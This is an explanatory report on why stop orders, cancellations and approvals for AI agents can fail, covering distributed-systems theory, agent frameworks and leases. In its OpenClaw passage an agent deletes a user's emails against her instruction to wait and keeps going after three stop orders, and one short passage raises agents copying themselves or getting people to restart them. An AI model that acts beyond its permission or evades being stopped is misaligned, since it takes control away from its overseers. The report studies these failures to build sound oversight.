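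Lampson's argument concerns a message being delivered when the crash happens. In this proof, the sender accepts the lost message after all the crashes are over, so restarting everything does not remove the danger. *The Fault Span of Crash Failures* (Varghese and Jayaram, 2000) extends the construction to other tasks and shows, for example, that under these conditions no protocol can reliably pass around a token that only one machine may hold at a time.

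The theorem assumes that message contents are not read, which isn't true of agents, but Lampson's argument doesn't need that assumption. An invoice number in a message identifies the payment, but a receiver with no memory cannot tell whether it has seen that number before.

### What surviving storage changes

The theorem does not apply if even one bit of memory survives each crash. Lynch and colleagues point out that a protocol by Baratz and Segall works under that condition. Varghese and Jayaram describe two methods that need no storage. A restarted machine can wait until every old packet must have expired, which requires a known limit on how long packets last and delays each restart. Or it can label its packets with a new random number, so that it can recognise and ignore replies to packets it sent before the crash. The second method fails only if a number repeats, but generating truly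 random numbers just after a crash is tricky.

None of these methods closes the gap in the table. In the formal model, a station delivers a message and updates its memory in a single step. A harness that charges a card at another company and then writes to its own disk takes two steps, and adding disk space does not combine them into one.

Lampson describes a protocol in which everything survives a crash. Each message carries an identifier, and the receiver accepts each identifier only once. This protocol never loses or repeats a message, but it requires a write to stable storage for each one. The equivalent for an agent is an idempotency key that the harness saves together with the intention to charge. The new process can then safely re-send the request in both of the doubtful rows until the service deletes the key.

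### Restarting a step and replaying a journal

LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, divides a job into steps and saves the job's state between them. If a step pauses to ask for approval, LangGraph reruns that step from the beginning when the job resumes. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with small scripted workflows that used no language model. One step performed an action and then asked for approval. After the approval, the step ran again and repeated the action.

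The duplicate came from the framework's normal, documented way of resuming, not from a crash. Khan found the same behaviour in LangGraph's JavaScript version. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows, LangGraph re-ran the step containing the approval every time, but effects in steps that had already finished happened only once. A developer can therefore avoid this duplicate by putting the effect in its own step. Three other frameworks (LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK) keep finished work across a pause, and the effect happened only once in each of them.

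Temporal uses durable execution, which writes the result of each completed step to a journal. After a crash, a new process runs the job's code from the start but takes the results of completed steps from the journal instead of performing them again. Khan let a step perform its effect, shut down the process while the job was waiting for approval, delivered the approval and started a new process. The new process replayed the whole history, and the effect happened only once.

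For an agent, the journal must also hold the language model's outputs. If the model ran again during a replay, it might choose a different tool or different arguments, and the saved results would no longer match its calls.

The journal does not cover a step that takes effect but is never recorded as complete. If the process dies just after the payment service has charged the card, the journal looks the same as if the charge had never happened. Khan's replay test does not cover this case, because the step had finished before the shutdown and Khan limited every step to one attempt. Letting Temporal retry the step could charge the card twice, but without a retry the card might never be charged. In another of Khan's tests, a step ran past its deadline and took effect after Temporal had reported a time-out to the job.

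Durable execution is still a large improvement. If a job of twenty steps crashes during the twelfth, the first eleven are not lost or repeated, and only the twelfth is in doubt. That step still needs an idempotency key or a reliable way to look up its outcome.

### A flight and a hotel, or neither

Some jobs must succeed at two services or at neither, such as booking a flight and a hotel room for the same trip. Databases handle such cases with two-phase commit, in which one machine acts as coordinator. In the first phase, the coordinator asks each service whether it can complete its part. A service that votes yes saves its part to disk and can no longer back out. In the second phase, the coordinator decides to commit if every service voted yes, and to abort if any voted no or failed to answer. It saves the decision and sends it to every service.

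Suppose the airline votes yes and then hears nothing. If the hotel also voted yes, the coordinator may have committed and the hotel may already have confirmed the room, so releasing the seat would be wrong. If the hotel voted no, the coordinator aborted, so issuing the ticket would be wrong. The airline can't tell which happened, because it has received the same messages in both cases. Asking the hotel helps only if the hotel is reachable and knows the decision. Until the airline learns the outcome, it has to hold the seat, even though the booking may have been aborted.

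Engineers call this blocking. Two-phase commit guarantees that the two services never decide differently (safety), but not that they eventually decide (liveness). Several machines can share the coordinator's role so that one crash does not stop everything, but they must then agree among themselves. The FLP theorem, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), applies to that agreement too. If there is no limit on how long messages can take to arrive, good engineering can make blocking rare but cannot guarantee that every job will finish.

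Two-phase commit also requires each service to lock its stock until a coordinator run by someone else replies, and an airline has little reason to agree to that. It may instead offer a hold that lapses after a day. This limits the wait, but the trip can again be left half-booked. If the agent confirms the flight and then cannot reach the hotel until the hold on the room has lapsed, the traveller has a flight but no room.

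### Sagas and what they cannot undo

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a different approach, the saga, in 1987. Each step takes effect immediately and comes with a compensating action that reverses it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. No service has to lock anything while it waits for the others.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses a holiday booking as its example. An agent books a hotel room along with plane tickets and a hire car, and finishes by emailing a confirmation. It can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it cannot unsend the email. Other people may also act on a booking before the agent cancels it. If the agent briefly takes the hotel's last room, another guest may go elsewhere, and cancelling does not bring that guest back.

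Compensating actions are tool calls too. The reply to a cancellation can get lost, and the process can crash half-way through several cancellations, so they need the same journal and keys as the original steps. If a hotel refuses to cancel, a person has to resolve it. A better model can reduce the damage by choosing refundable bookings, reading the cancellation terms and sending the email last, but it cannot reverse an action that the service provides no way to undo.

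### Holding back what cannot be undone

Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, combines sagas with a delay. It performs reversible actions such as reservations immediately and cancels them if the job fails. It queues irreversible ones such as emails, and releases them only when the job's other steps have succeeded and no earlier work on the same resources is pending. Meanwhile, it notifies the agent that the email is queued.

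Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop, in which each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of failing. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57 per cent) without leaving duplicates or half-finished work. Six alternatives, including a plain saga, completed between 0 and 7 per cent of the tasks. A seventh, which restores a checkpoint and replays from there, completed 16 of 30, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer Atomix to checkpoints for recovery alone. The failure rate was far higher than a real service would have, and the researchers built their own versions of the alternatives.

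Atomix's clearer advantage is with irreversible actions. In a separate test, it released none of the 500 emails it was supposed to block and all of the 500 it was supposed to send. This works only if every tool call passes through Atomix and a developer has labelled each irreversible action correctly.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back external effects until software has checked the whole task. It is mainly meant to catch harmful combinations of steps that look harmless one at a time. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it, and posts the summary to a chat channel. The text of the final post may be the same whether or not it derives from the secret, so checking the post alone may not be enough. Cordon therefore tracks where each result came from. It stopped all 45 risky workflows in the test before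 any harmful effect, while existing kinds of defence stopped 14. This improvement came from giving the check more information, without changing the model. Cordon can also undo changes to local files, in a median of about 4 milliseconds, but it cannot undo an external effect once released.

If an agent's effects are held back until the job finishes, the agent must carry on without the real replies to them. That is acceptable for a confirmation email at the end of a booking. But if the agent must email the traveller a question and read the answer before choosing a hotel, the email cannot wait until the booking is complete. The developer must then split the job in two, with the email sent at the end of the first part, and cancelling the second part will not recall it.

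The release can also fail part-way. If a job ends with two irreversible actions, such as a bank transfer and an email, Atomix may complete one while the other keeps failing. Mohammadi and colleagues state that no software above the level of the tools can make different services release their effects together, so Atomix reports the partial result to the operator. They also do not claim exactly-once behaviour across crashes. If Atomix's process dies after it releases an email but before it records the release, the new process has no record of the release and may repeat it, like the harness that charged first and recorded second. An operator can limit the damage by allowing only one irreversible action per job and placing it last, so that at most one such action is in doubt.

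## An inbox emptied after the order to stop: stopping an agent by message

The remedies for lost replies and crashes help an agent finish its job. Sometimes, though, the overseer wants the agent to stop at once, and the order to stop is also a message that may arrive late, sit unread or never arrive.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used her phone to order an AI agent to stop deleting emails, and it kept going. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that takes instructions through chat apps and was running on a Mac mini. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting them anyway. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The deletions continued until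 she ran to the Mac mini and "killed all the processes on the host", according to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and a screenshot of the chat.

*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshot moved mail to the trash only if it was older than 15 February and not on a list of messages to keep, so some of the inbox may have survived.

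The agent may have read the orders and ignored them, it may not have received them in time, or the deletions may already have been under way when the orders arrived. Yue could not tell from her phone which had happened, and each case has a different remedy.

### Did the agent understand and comply?

The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary to stay within the model's limit on text. According to Yue, the summary left out her instruction to wait.

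A model that has lost an instruction cannot follow it, however capable it is. But this instruction was lost inside the agent's own computer, where engineers can protect it. A better model may write a better summary. The harness can also keep standing instructions in a file that compaction doesn't touch. The agent added Yue's rule to such a file afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. A safer design would block every deletion until Yue approved it, whether or not the model still had her rule in its context.

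The lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after three new orders. Two lines of research address the possibility that an agent reads an order and disregards it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how agents can learn from rewards without learning to avoid interruption. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) examines how to build an agent that cooperates when people correct it or shut it down, even though a shutdown would usually prevent it from achieving its goals.

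### Did the orders reach the model?

OpenClaw's harness compared each incoming message with a list of stop words. If the message matched, the harness ended the run without involving the model. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the list had six entries at the time: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The harness ignored capitalization, but the whole message had to match an entry. None of Yue's three orders worked, although "stop" alone would have.

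Any other message joined a queue. OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), which dates from January, describes a default setting under which the harness held new messages until the current run ended and then gave them to the model together. With that setting, the agent would have read "STOP OPENCLAW" only after it finished clearing the inbox. Yue's post does not mention her settings, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Another setting, "steer", passed messages to the model during the run, but only after the current tool call finished.

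No theorem made this behavior necessary, and the project changed it quickly. The notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list new stop phrases that cover all three of Yue's orders, and stop words in several other languages. A later version of the queue page, OpenClaw's *Command queue*, gives "steer" as the default. The harness still requires an exact match, so it treats "please stop deleting my email" as an ordinary message. This strictness makes sense because someone who writes "stop the newsletter" wants the agent to keep working. A capable model could tell the two requests apart, but only if it reads the message in time.

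OpenClaw's *Steering queue* now warns that a plain-language request to stop does not confirm that the run has stopped, and that the agent may not have read a message even if it was acknowledged. The explicit stop command takes a separate path and reports what happened.

### What was already under way?

Even a message that reaches the model promptly may come too late to prevent some deletions. In "steer" mode, OpenClaw lets a running tool call finish, and if the model has requested several calls in parallel, they all run. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that loop ran inside a single tool call, the model would have received her orders only after the loop ended. Background processes need a separate command to stop, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

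Killing every process on the Mac mini prevents new requests, but it cannot recall a request already sent to the mail provider. The loss is small if each request deletes one email, but stopping the agent just after it sends a request to delete ten thousand saves none of them.

Engineers can fix much of this, including the defects in how some harnesses cancel running work. But even if the agent reads every order as soon as it arrives, obeys it and abandons all unfinished calls, the network can still lose an order before it reaches the agent.

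### The Two Generals

Jim Gray gave this problem its standard form in 1978. In the version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

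General A sends General B a plan to attack at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that B has the plan, so B sends an acknowledgement. B does not know whether it arrived, and so does not know whether A will attack. A can acknowledge B's acknowledgement, but then A does not know whether that message arrived.

An overseer and an agent face this problem when one must take over from the other. Suppose an agent answers a company's emergency phone line, and a supervisor wants to take over at midnight. The agent should stop if and only if the supervisor starts. Otherwise either both of them answer calls or nobody does. If no messages get through, the agent should carry on. No protocol can guarantee all this and still sometimes complete a handover:

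1. Suppose such a protocol exists. Of all the runs in which the handover happens, take one with the fewest delivered messages.
2. At least one message arrives in that run, because an agent that has heard nothing carries on working.
3. Now suppose that the network loses the last of the delivered messages and everything sent after it. The sender of that message has received exactly what it received before, so it still goes ahead with the handover.
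4. The protocol guarantees that both sides go ahead or neither does, so the other side goes ahead too. The handover has now happened with one message fewer, which contradicts step 1.

Adding more acknowledgements does not help, because the proof works for any number of messages.

### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the result by what each side knows about the other's knowledge. When the order to hand over arrives, the agent knows about it. When the agent's acknowledgement arrives, the supervisor knows that the agent knows. When the supervisor's reply arrives, the agent knows that the supervisor knows that the agent knows. Each message adds at most one such level of knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

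A puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss shows how these levels can affect what people can work out. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes at once, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time.

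The father told the children something each already knew. But Alice did not know that Bob knew it until the father announced it, and she needed to know that to work out the answer. Telling each child privately would not have helped. Sending separate messages to an agent and its overseers has the same problem, because each recipient learns the content but not who else has received it.

*Common knowledge revisited* states two theorems that connect this idea to the generals. First, whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Second, where communication is not guaranteed, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would also be common knowledge without any communication. So, as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* puts it, it can never be common knowledge that a message has arrived. This is true even when the messenger gets through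 every time.

The proof uses a chain of indistinguishable runs. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every run that such a chain connects to the actual one. Removing the delivered messages one at a time, from last to first, gives a chain from the actual run to a run with no messages. The agent has not received the order in that run, so "the agent has received the order" cannot be common knowledge in the actual run.

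### What the theorem forbids and what it allows

The theorem doesn't rule out an agent that stops as soon as the first order arrives. If the agent's acknowledgement gets through, the supervisor also knows that it has stopped. The agent doesn't know that the supervisor knows, but an ordinary emergency stop doesn't require it to.

Under the theorem, the supervisor and the agent can never both be sure that the stop is in force, sure that the other is sure, and so on. No protocol can even guarantee that the supervisor will learn that the stop is in force, because the network may lose every acknowledgement. A supervisor who hears nothing cannot tell whether the order or the acknowledgement was lost, and so is in the same position as the agent whose payment request timed out.

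Unlike that agent, which may do harm by repeating a charge, the supervisor can safely repeat an order to stop, so software can send the order every second until an acknowledgement arrives. Each order should name the run it is meant to end, or a delayed copy might halt a job that someone has since restarted. The agent should never wait for confirmation before it stops, because the confirmation may also get lost.

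Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of common knowledge, which correspond to actions that both sides take eventually or within a set time of each other. Many practical systems can attain these forms, but only if messages are sure to arrive.

### Adding a random choice

In 1992, George Varghese and Nancy Lynch showed that the two sides can coordinate if they accept a small chance of disagreement. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) describes the protocol and calculates exactly how small that chance can be.

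The protocol lasts for *R* rounds, and both sides send a message in every round. One side secretly picks a whole number *k* from 1 to *R*, with each equally likely, and includes it in its messages. Each side keeps a level, which starts at 0 and rises to 1 when that side hears from the other. When a side learns that the other has reached level *n*, its own level rises to *n* + 1. After the last round, a side goes ahead with the handover only if it knows *k*, its level is at least *k*, and it knows that both sides want the handover.

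The two levels never differ by more than one, so the sides disagree only if *k* equals the higher level, which has a probability of 1/*R*. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and the link fails when the supervisor has reached level 50 and the agent level 49. There is a 49 per cent chance that both go ahead, a 50 per cent chance that neither does, and a 1 per cent chance that only the supervisor does.

No protocol can guarantee a chance of disagreement below 1/*R*. Let ε be the highest chance of disagreement that the two sides accept. At level 0, a side must not go ahead, because the other might not want the handover. If every message arrives, both sides reach level *R* and must go ahead. Each extra level can raise a side's chance of going ahead by at most ε, because otherwise the two sides' chances would differ by more than ε in some run. The chance must therefore rise from 0 to 1 in *R* steps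 of at most ε, so ε ≥ 1/*R*. Varghese and Lynch had proved a slightly lower limit, 1/(*R* + 1), which Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised to 1/*R*.

High reliability therefore takes many rounds. At one round per second, reducing the chance of disagreement to one in a thousand takes nearly 17 minutes, and reducing it to one in a million takes more than 11 days. The result also assumes that neither side crashes, that rounds finish on time, and that the cause of the losses does not depend on *k*.

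The limit applies to the worst possible pattern of losses, and losses on ordinary networks are usually less severe. If a network lost one message in ten at random, it would lose all ten copies of a stop order only once in ten billion attempts. But real networks often lose many messages at once, as when a cut cable stops every copy.

### A confusion with the halting problem

An operating system can end any program after ten minutes without knowing whether it would ever have finished on its own. People sometimes cite the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, to argue that nobody can reliably stop an AI system, but his theorem only rules out a general method for predicting whether a program will finish.

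In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply Turing's theorem to AI safety. They imagine a checker that can correctly determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. They then construct a program that runs another program, *T*, and does something harmful if *T* finishes. Checking this combined program would show whether *T* ever finishes. Since no program can determine that in every case, no such checker can exist. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

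The proof is sound, but its conclusion holds only if containment means stopping every harmful program while letting every harmless one run to its end. A checker that may also refuse doubtful programs is possible, but it will refuse some harmless ones. A time limit also changes the problem. If the combined program can run for only ten minutes, it does harm only if *T* finishes within that time, which anyone can check by running *T* alone for ten minutes.

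A timer does not make an agent safe, because the agent can do damage before time runs out. It may also copy itself to another machine or persuade someone to restart it, and more capable agents may be better at both. These are serious security problems, but Turing's theorem has no bearing on them.

### Permissions that lapse by themselves

A timer also helps with lost messages, because both sides can track time even when the link between them is broken. A lease is a permission that lapses after a set time unless someone renews it. The overseer can stop the agent by not renewing the lease, so no message has to arrive. This is consistent with the theorem about common knowledge, which allows for facts that need no communication. If both sides agree in the morning that a permission ends at noon, each will know by early afternoon that it has ended.

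Suppose a tool accepts an agent's calls only while a 30-second lease is valid, and the tool's clock may be wrong by up to 1 per cent. A slow clock may take up to 30.3 seconds to count 30, so the tool will stop accepting new calls within 30.3 seconds of the last renewal. If every accepted call finishes within 10 seconds, the agent's effects will end within 40.3 seconds of that renewal. In general, if the lease lasts *L* seconds, the clock error is at most *e* and each call takes at most *C* seconds, new calls will stop within *L*(1 + *e*) seconds of the last renewal and effects will end within *L*(1 + *e*) + *C* seconds.

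If calls have no time limit, only the first of these limits holds. Just before the lease ends, the tool might accept a request to delete 100,000 emails and then work on it for an hour.

The tool itself must check the lease when a request arrives and refuse the request if the lease has expired. If the harness checked the lease before sending each request instead, a request that then spent forty minutes in the network would still take effect, even if the lease had expired by then.

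Renewals can be late as well. If the last renewal took a minute to arrive and the tool then started a new 30-second count, the agent would work for a minute longer than the overseer expected. To prevent this, the tool can request each renewal and count the 30 seconds from the time of the request. The overseer can reply only after that time, so the lease ends within 30.3 seconds of its last reply. An overseer whose clock may run 1 per cent fast should wait until that clock shows about 30.6 seconds.

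A shorter lease allows a quicker stop but makes unwanted stops more likely. In the table, the tool requests a renewal once a third of the lease has passed and repeats the request until it gets one. The clock error is 1 per cent, and accepted calls finish within 10 seconds.

| Lease | New actions end within | Effects end within | Break in the link that the agent can always survive | Renewals per day |
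|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 6.06 seconds | 16.06 seconds | Just under 4 seconds | 43,200 |
| 30 seconds | 30.3 seconds | 40.3 seconds | Just under 20 seconds | 8,640 |
| 5 minutes | 303 seconds | 313 seconds | Just over 3 minutes | 864 |

Nobody can approve an agent's work by hand every ten seconds, so software has to renew the lease until the overseer presses a stop button. If that software runs on a server, the order to stop must travel there from the overseer's phone, and the network can lose it. If it runs on the phone, the overseer can stop the renewals without sending a message, either by pressing the button or by switching the phone off.

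Mail providers don't check leases of this kind. Yue would have needed a small gateway on another machine to hold her mailbox password and refuse requests once the lease lapsed. With a 30-second lease renewed from her phone, the gateway would have stopped accepting deletions at most 30.3 seconds after the last renewal, whether or not OpenClaw read her messages. The 10-second limit on effects would then have to cover the mail provider's work as well as the gateway's. Yue could also have withdrawn the agent's credentials, but every system that accepts them has to be notified.

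With a lease, a broken link can halt an agent that nobody wanted to stop. Yue's agent would have halted whenever her phone lost its signal for long enough, which would do little harm when the job is tidying old email. A booking agent might halt after buying the flight but before reserving the hotel. On the emergency phone line, the supervisor can wait for the lease to lapse and then take over, knowing that the agent will accept no new calls. But if the link fails while the supervisor is asleep, the lease still lapses and nobody answers new calls. The company could reduce the harm with a recorded message that plays without a lease and gives callers another number.

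## Six agent frameworks tested: what pause, cancel and time-out do

When an order to stop reaches the harness, the harness at least should stop. Khan's July 2026 audit, *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether this happens in six open-source frameworks, the libraries developers use to build a harness: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. All six let some action through after a pause, a cancellation or a time-out.

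In Khan's scripted workflows, each effect added a line to a log, and Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure. The workflows used no language model, so any failure came from the framework's own code, and a better model would not have changed the log.

### Four promises

Khan tested four promises that an operator might reasonably read into the words "pause", "reject", "resume" and "cancel":

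1. While a run waits for a human decision, no action that needs the decision takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. Each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
4. Once the caller learns that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

All four are safety properties. An action counts as having taken effect once the tool can no longer undo it, for example when the tool hands an email over for delivery.

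None of the frameworks formally makes these promises. LangGraph's documentation comes close by saying the feature can "pause graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses, not just one branch. Khan reports a mismatch between what operators are likely to expect and what happens, and leaves the maintainers to decide which cases are bugs.

The third promise failed only in the two versions of LangGraph, which repeat the work done before an approval when the run resumes. The table gives the results for the other promises. A "threaded" tool runs on a separate thread and blocks that thread until the work is done. An "asynchronous" tool returns control whenever it has to wait.

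| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Threaded tool after cancellation | Asynchronous tool after cancellation | Tool after a time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Runs | Takes effect | Stops | Takes effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Runs | Takes effect | No result | Stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Runs | Takes effect | Stops | Takes effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Runs | Takes effect | Stops | Stops if asynchronous; the SDK refuses to put a time-out on other tools |
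| CrewAI | Offers no approval before an action | Takes effect | No result | Takes effect, and only then does the caller learn of the time-out |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Runs | Does not apply | Takes effect | Takes effect |

When an action runs during the pause, the second promise also fails, because a rejection comes too late to prevent the action. CrewAI asks for human comments only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test.

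### Why an approval holds one action and not another

Suppose an agent handling a complaint plans two actions in one turn. It will refund $40, which needs a supervisor's approval, and email the customer that the refund is on its way. The framework starts both branches together. The refund branch stops to wait for the supervisor while the email branch sends the email. If the supervisor then rejects the refund, the customer will already have an email saying it is coming.

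All five implementations that offer an approval step behaved this way, although they schedule work differently. A faster supervisor would not have helped, because in every case the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to the program that could relay the supervisor's decision.

To check whether the hand-built examples were unusual, Khan also looked for the problem in the 1,000 random workflows for the Python version of LangGraph. In each step of a job, LangGraph runs every branch that is ready. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch. So LangGraph finishes the step in which the approval comes up and then halts.

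As the last figure suggests, a developer can easily make an action wait for approval by placing it after the approval step on the same branch. In the example, the email should follow the refund. But in many agents the model chooses at run time which calls to make together, and the framework gives no warning when the model chooses badly.

### How often models make such plans

Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless look-up tools, and ran every task 100 times per model. The first column of figures below shows how often a model that used the consequential tool requested it in the same turn as a look-up. For the second column, Khan connected live models to LangGraph on three tasks known to produce these combined requests, and recorded how often the consequential action ran during the approval pause.

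| Model | Plans with parallel calls, ten tasks | Action ran during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (two versions) | 0% | 0% |

Whenever a model made such a plan, the action ran during the pause. This was almost inevitable because Khan's workflow put the approval and the consequential action on separate branches. The results from the random workflows suggest that if the approval had come before the action, the action would have waited and only the look-ups would have run. The second column shows what a badly arranged workflow does with real models' plans, so it doesn't estimate how often a carefully built agent fails.

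The problem was rarer on tasks that Khan did not write. In τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service work for a shop and an airline, GPT-4o and Claude made tool calls in 431 turns. Both tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that included a change also included a look-up. GPT-4o requested two changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with changes, and Claude never did.

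This caution disappeared when a job plainly consisted of two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team. GPT-4o requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common. In τ-bench's reference answers, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the newest models. A more capable model might not do better, though. Requesting independent actions together saves time, and it is sensible if the approval step can be assumed to hold back every action it should. A model that makes its changes one at a time lowers the risk, but the operator is then relying on behavior that may change in the next version.

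Public evidence of harm is limited. Khan found 13 reports of related failures from users of LangGraph and LlamaIndex, but none describes a parallel action that ran while somebody was deciding. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, but it may also be rare.

### Defects that engineers can repair

Cancellation failed because a framework can stop waiting for a tool that runs on its own thread without stopping the thread itself. The framework then reports that the run is over, but the thread keeps going and its email or payment goes out afterwards. Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool at the points where it hands back control. JavaScript cannot interrupt the equivalent code, so the same logic that stopped cleanly in Python took effect after cancellation in JavaScript. An operator who presses "cancel" cannot see which kind of tool is running.

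The differences between the frameworks are the best evidence that these are defects and not limits. LlamaIndex stopped its tool at the deadline. The OpenAI SDK does not let developers set a time-out on a tool that it cannot interrupt, which is inconvenient but not misleading. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the work has finished, so the deadline has little effect, but the caller is not wrongly told that a running tool has stopped.

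Khan sets out three possible designs for a step that contains both an approval and another action. The framework can hold the other action until the decision, which is somewhat slower. It can let the action run, which breaks the guarantee. Or it can send every action through a checkpoint that tracks pending decisions. The first and third designs keep the guarantee, so this obstacle is much weaker than the Two Generals result, which leaves no protocol that works. Neither of these designs needs a better model, and no model can implement them from inside a framework that starts its calls in parallel.

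Fixing every framework would still leave part of the problem. No framework can recall a payment request already sent to the bank, even if it cleanly interrupts the tool that is waiting for the reply. The same was true of the deletions already sent to Yue's mail provider. What happens to the payment depends on whether the bank offers a way to cancel and on what the bank's answer means.

### Cancelling work on another machine

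The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month. Its cancellation rules therefore affect a large share of agents.

The agent's side cancels a single request by sending a notice or closing the connection, depending on how the two machines communicate. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server should then stop work. It may ignore the notice if it has already finished, does not recognise the request or cannot cancel it. A server that stops should not reply to the cancelled request, and the agent's side should ignore any reply that arrives later. Under the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), the sender should also cancel a request that times out and stop waiting for a reply.

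These rules keep software simple, but they require it to discard evidence. When an agent cancels a $40 charge, the charge may already have gone through. If the reply showing whether it did arrives a second later, the client is supposed to discard it. The server also has to treat any disconnection by the client as a cancellation, so a network fault can stop work that nobody wanted to stop.

The official Ruby software kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) never ends a tool by force, according to the protocol's documentation. A long-running tool has to keep checking whether someone has cancelled it. Under the protocol's older design, a request and its cancellation can travel over separate web connections, and the cancellation may arrive first. The server may then ignore the cancellation, because it refers to an unknown request, and carry out the request when it arrives. The calling program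 gets a "cancelled" error whichever arrives first, according to the kit's notes on its web client.

For longer jobs, a server can return a task number, which the agent's side uses to check the job's status. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* calls cancellation of these jobs "cooperative": the server must acknowledge the request to cancel but need not stop the work. The task may still show as "working" afterwards, and it may end as "completed". The agent's side may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. This is harmless for a weather report, but an agent that cancels a payment should keep the task number and keep checking until the task reaches a final state.

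Agents that hand work to other agents face the same difficulty. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes how agents from different vendors can exchange tasks without revealing their plans or tools. The caller therefore cannot see what is still running inside the other agent. The protocol has a command to cancel a task, but it also defines an error for tasks that cannot be cancelled. Redpanda's manual page for its version of the command, *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, says the caller gets the final state back if the agent has already finished. Google Cloud's equivalent page, *Method*, says only that if the agent supports cancellation, the caller should expect no more updates, so the agent may still be taking actions such as sending emails after the updates stop.

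There are good reasons to let the server decide whether to stop when it receives a cancellation. Only the server can determine whether stopping is safe, and if it is halfway through moving money between two accounts, it may need to finish. It may also have passed the job to another company that doesn't accept cancellations. Even a rule that forced every server to stop wouldn't prevent a charge made just before the cancellation arrived.

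However, servers could offer stronger guarantees than these protocols require. A payment service could check for a cancellation in the same database transaction that makes the charge. It could then answer every cancellation definitively, with either "stopped before charging" or "already charged". If the response got lost, the agent could safely request it again. Each service would need extra work to support this, and the guarantee could cover only changes in the service's own database.

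### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. The tool goes ahead only if the gate answers "release". The gate works through these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
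2. If it has already released an action with this key in this run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

The framework still starts the refund and the email together, but each must now pass the gate before it takes effect. The email waits for the supervisor only if the developer has marked it as needing approval too, so someone still has to decide which actions belong together. Look-ups and the model's own work continue during the wait. After a cancellation, a leftover thread can finish its calculations, but the gate blocks its request to act. Engineers call this kind of check a fence because it blocks every request from a stopped run.

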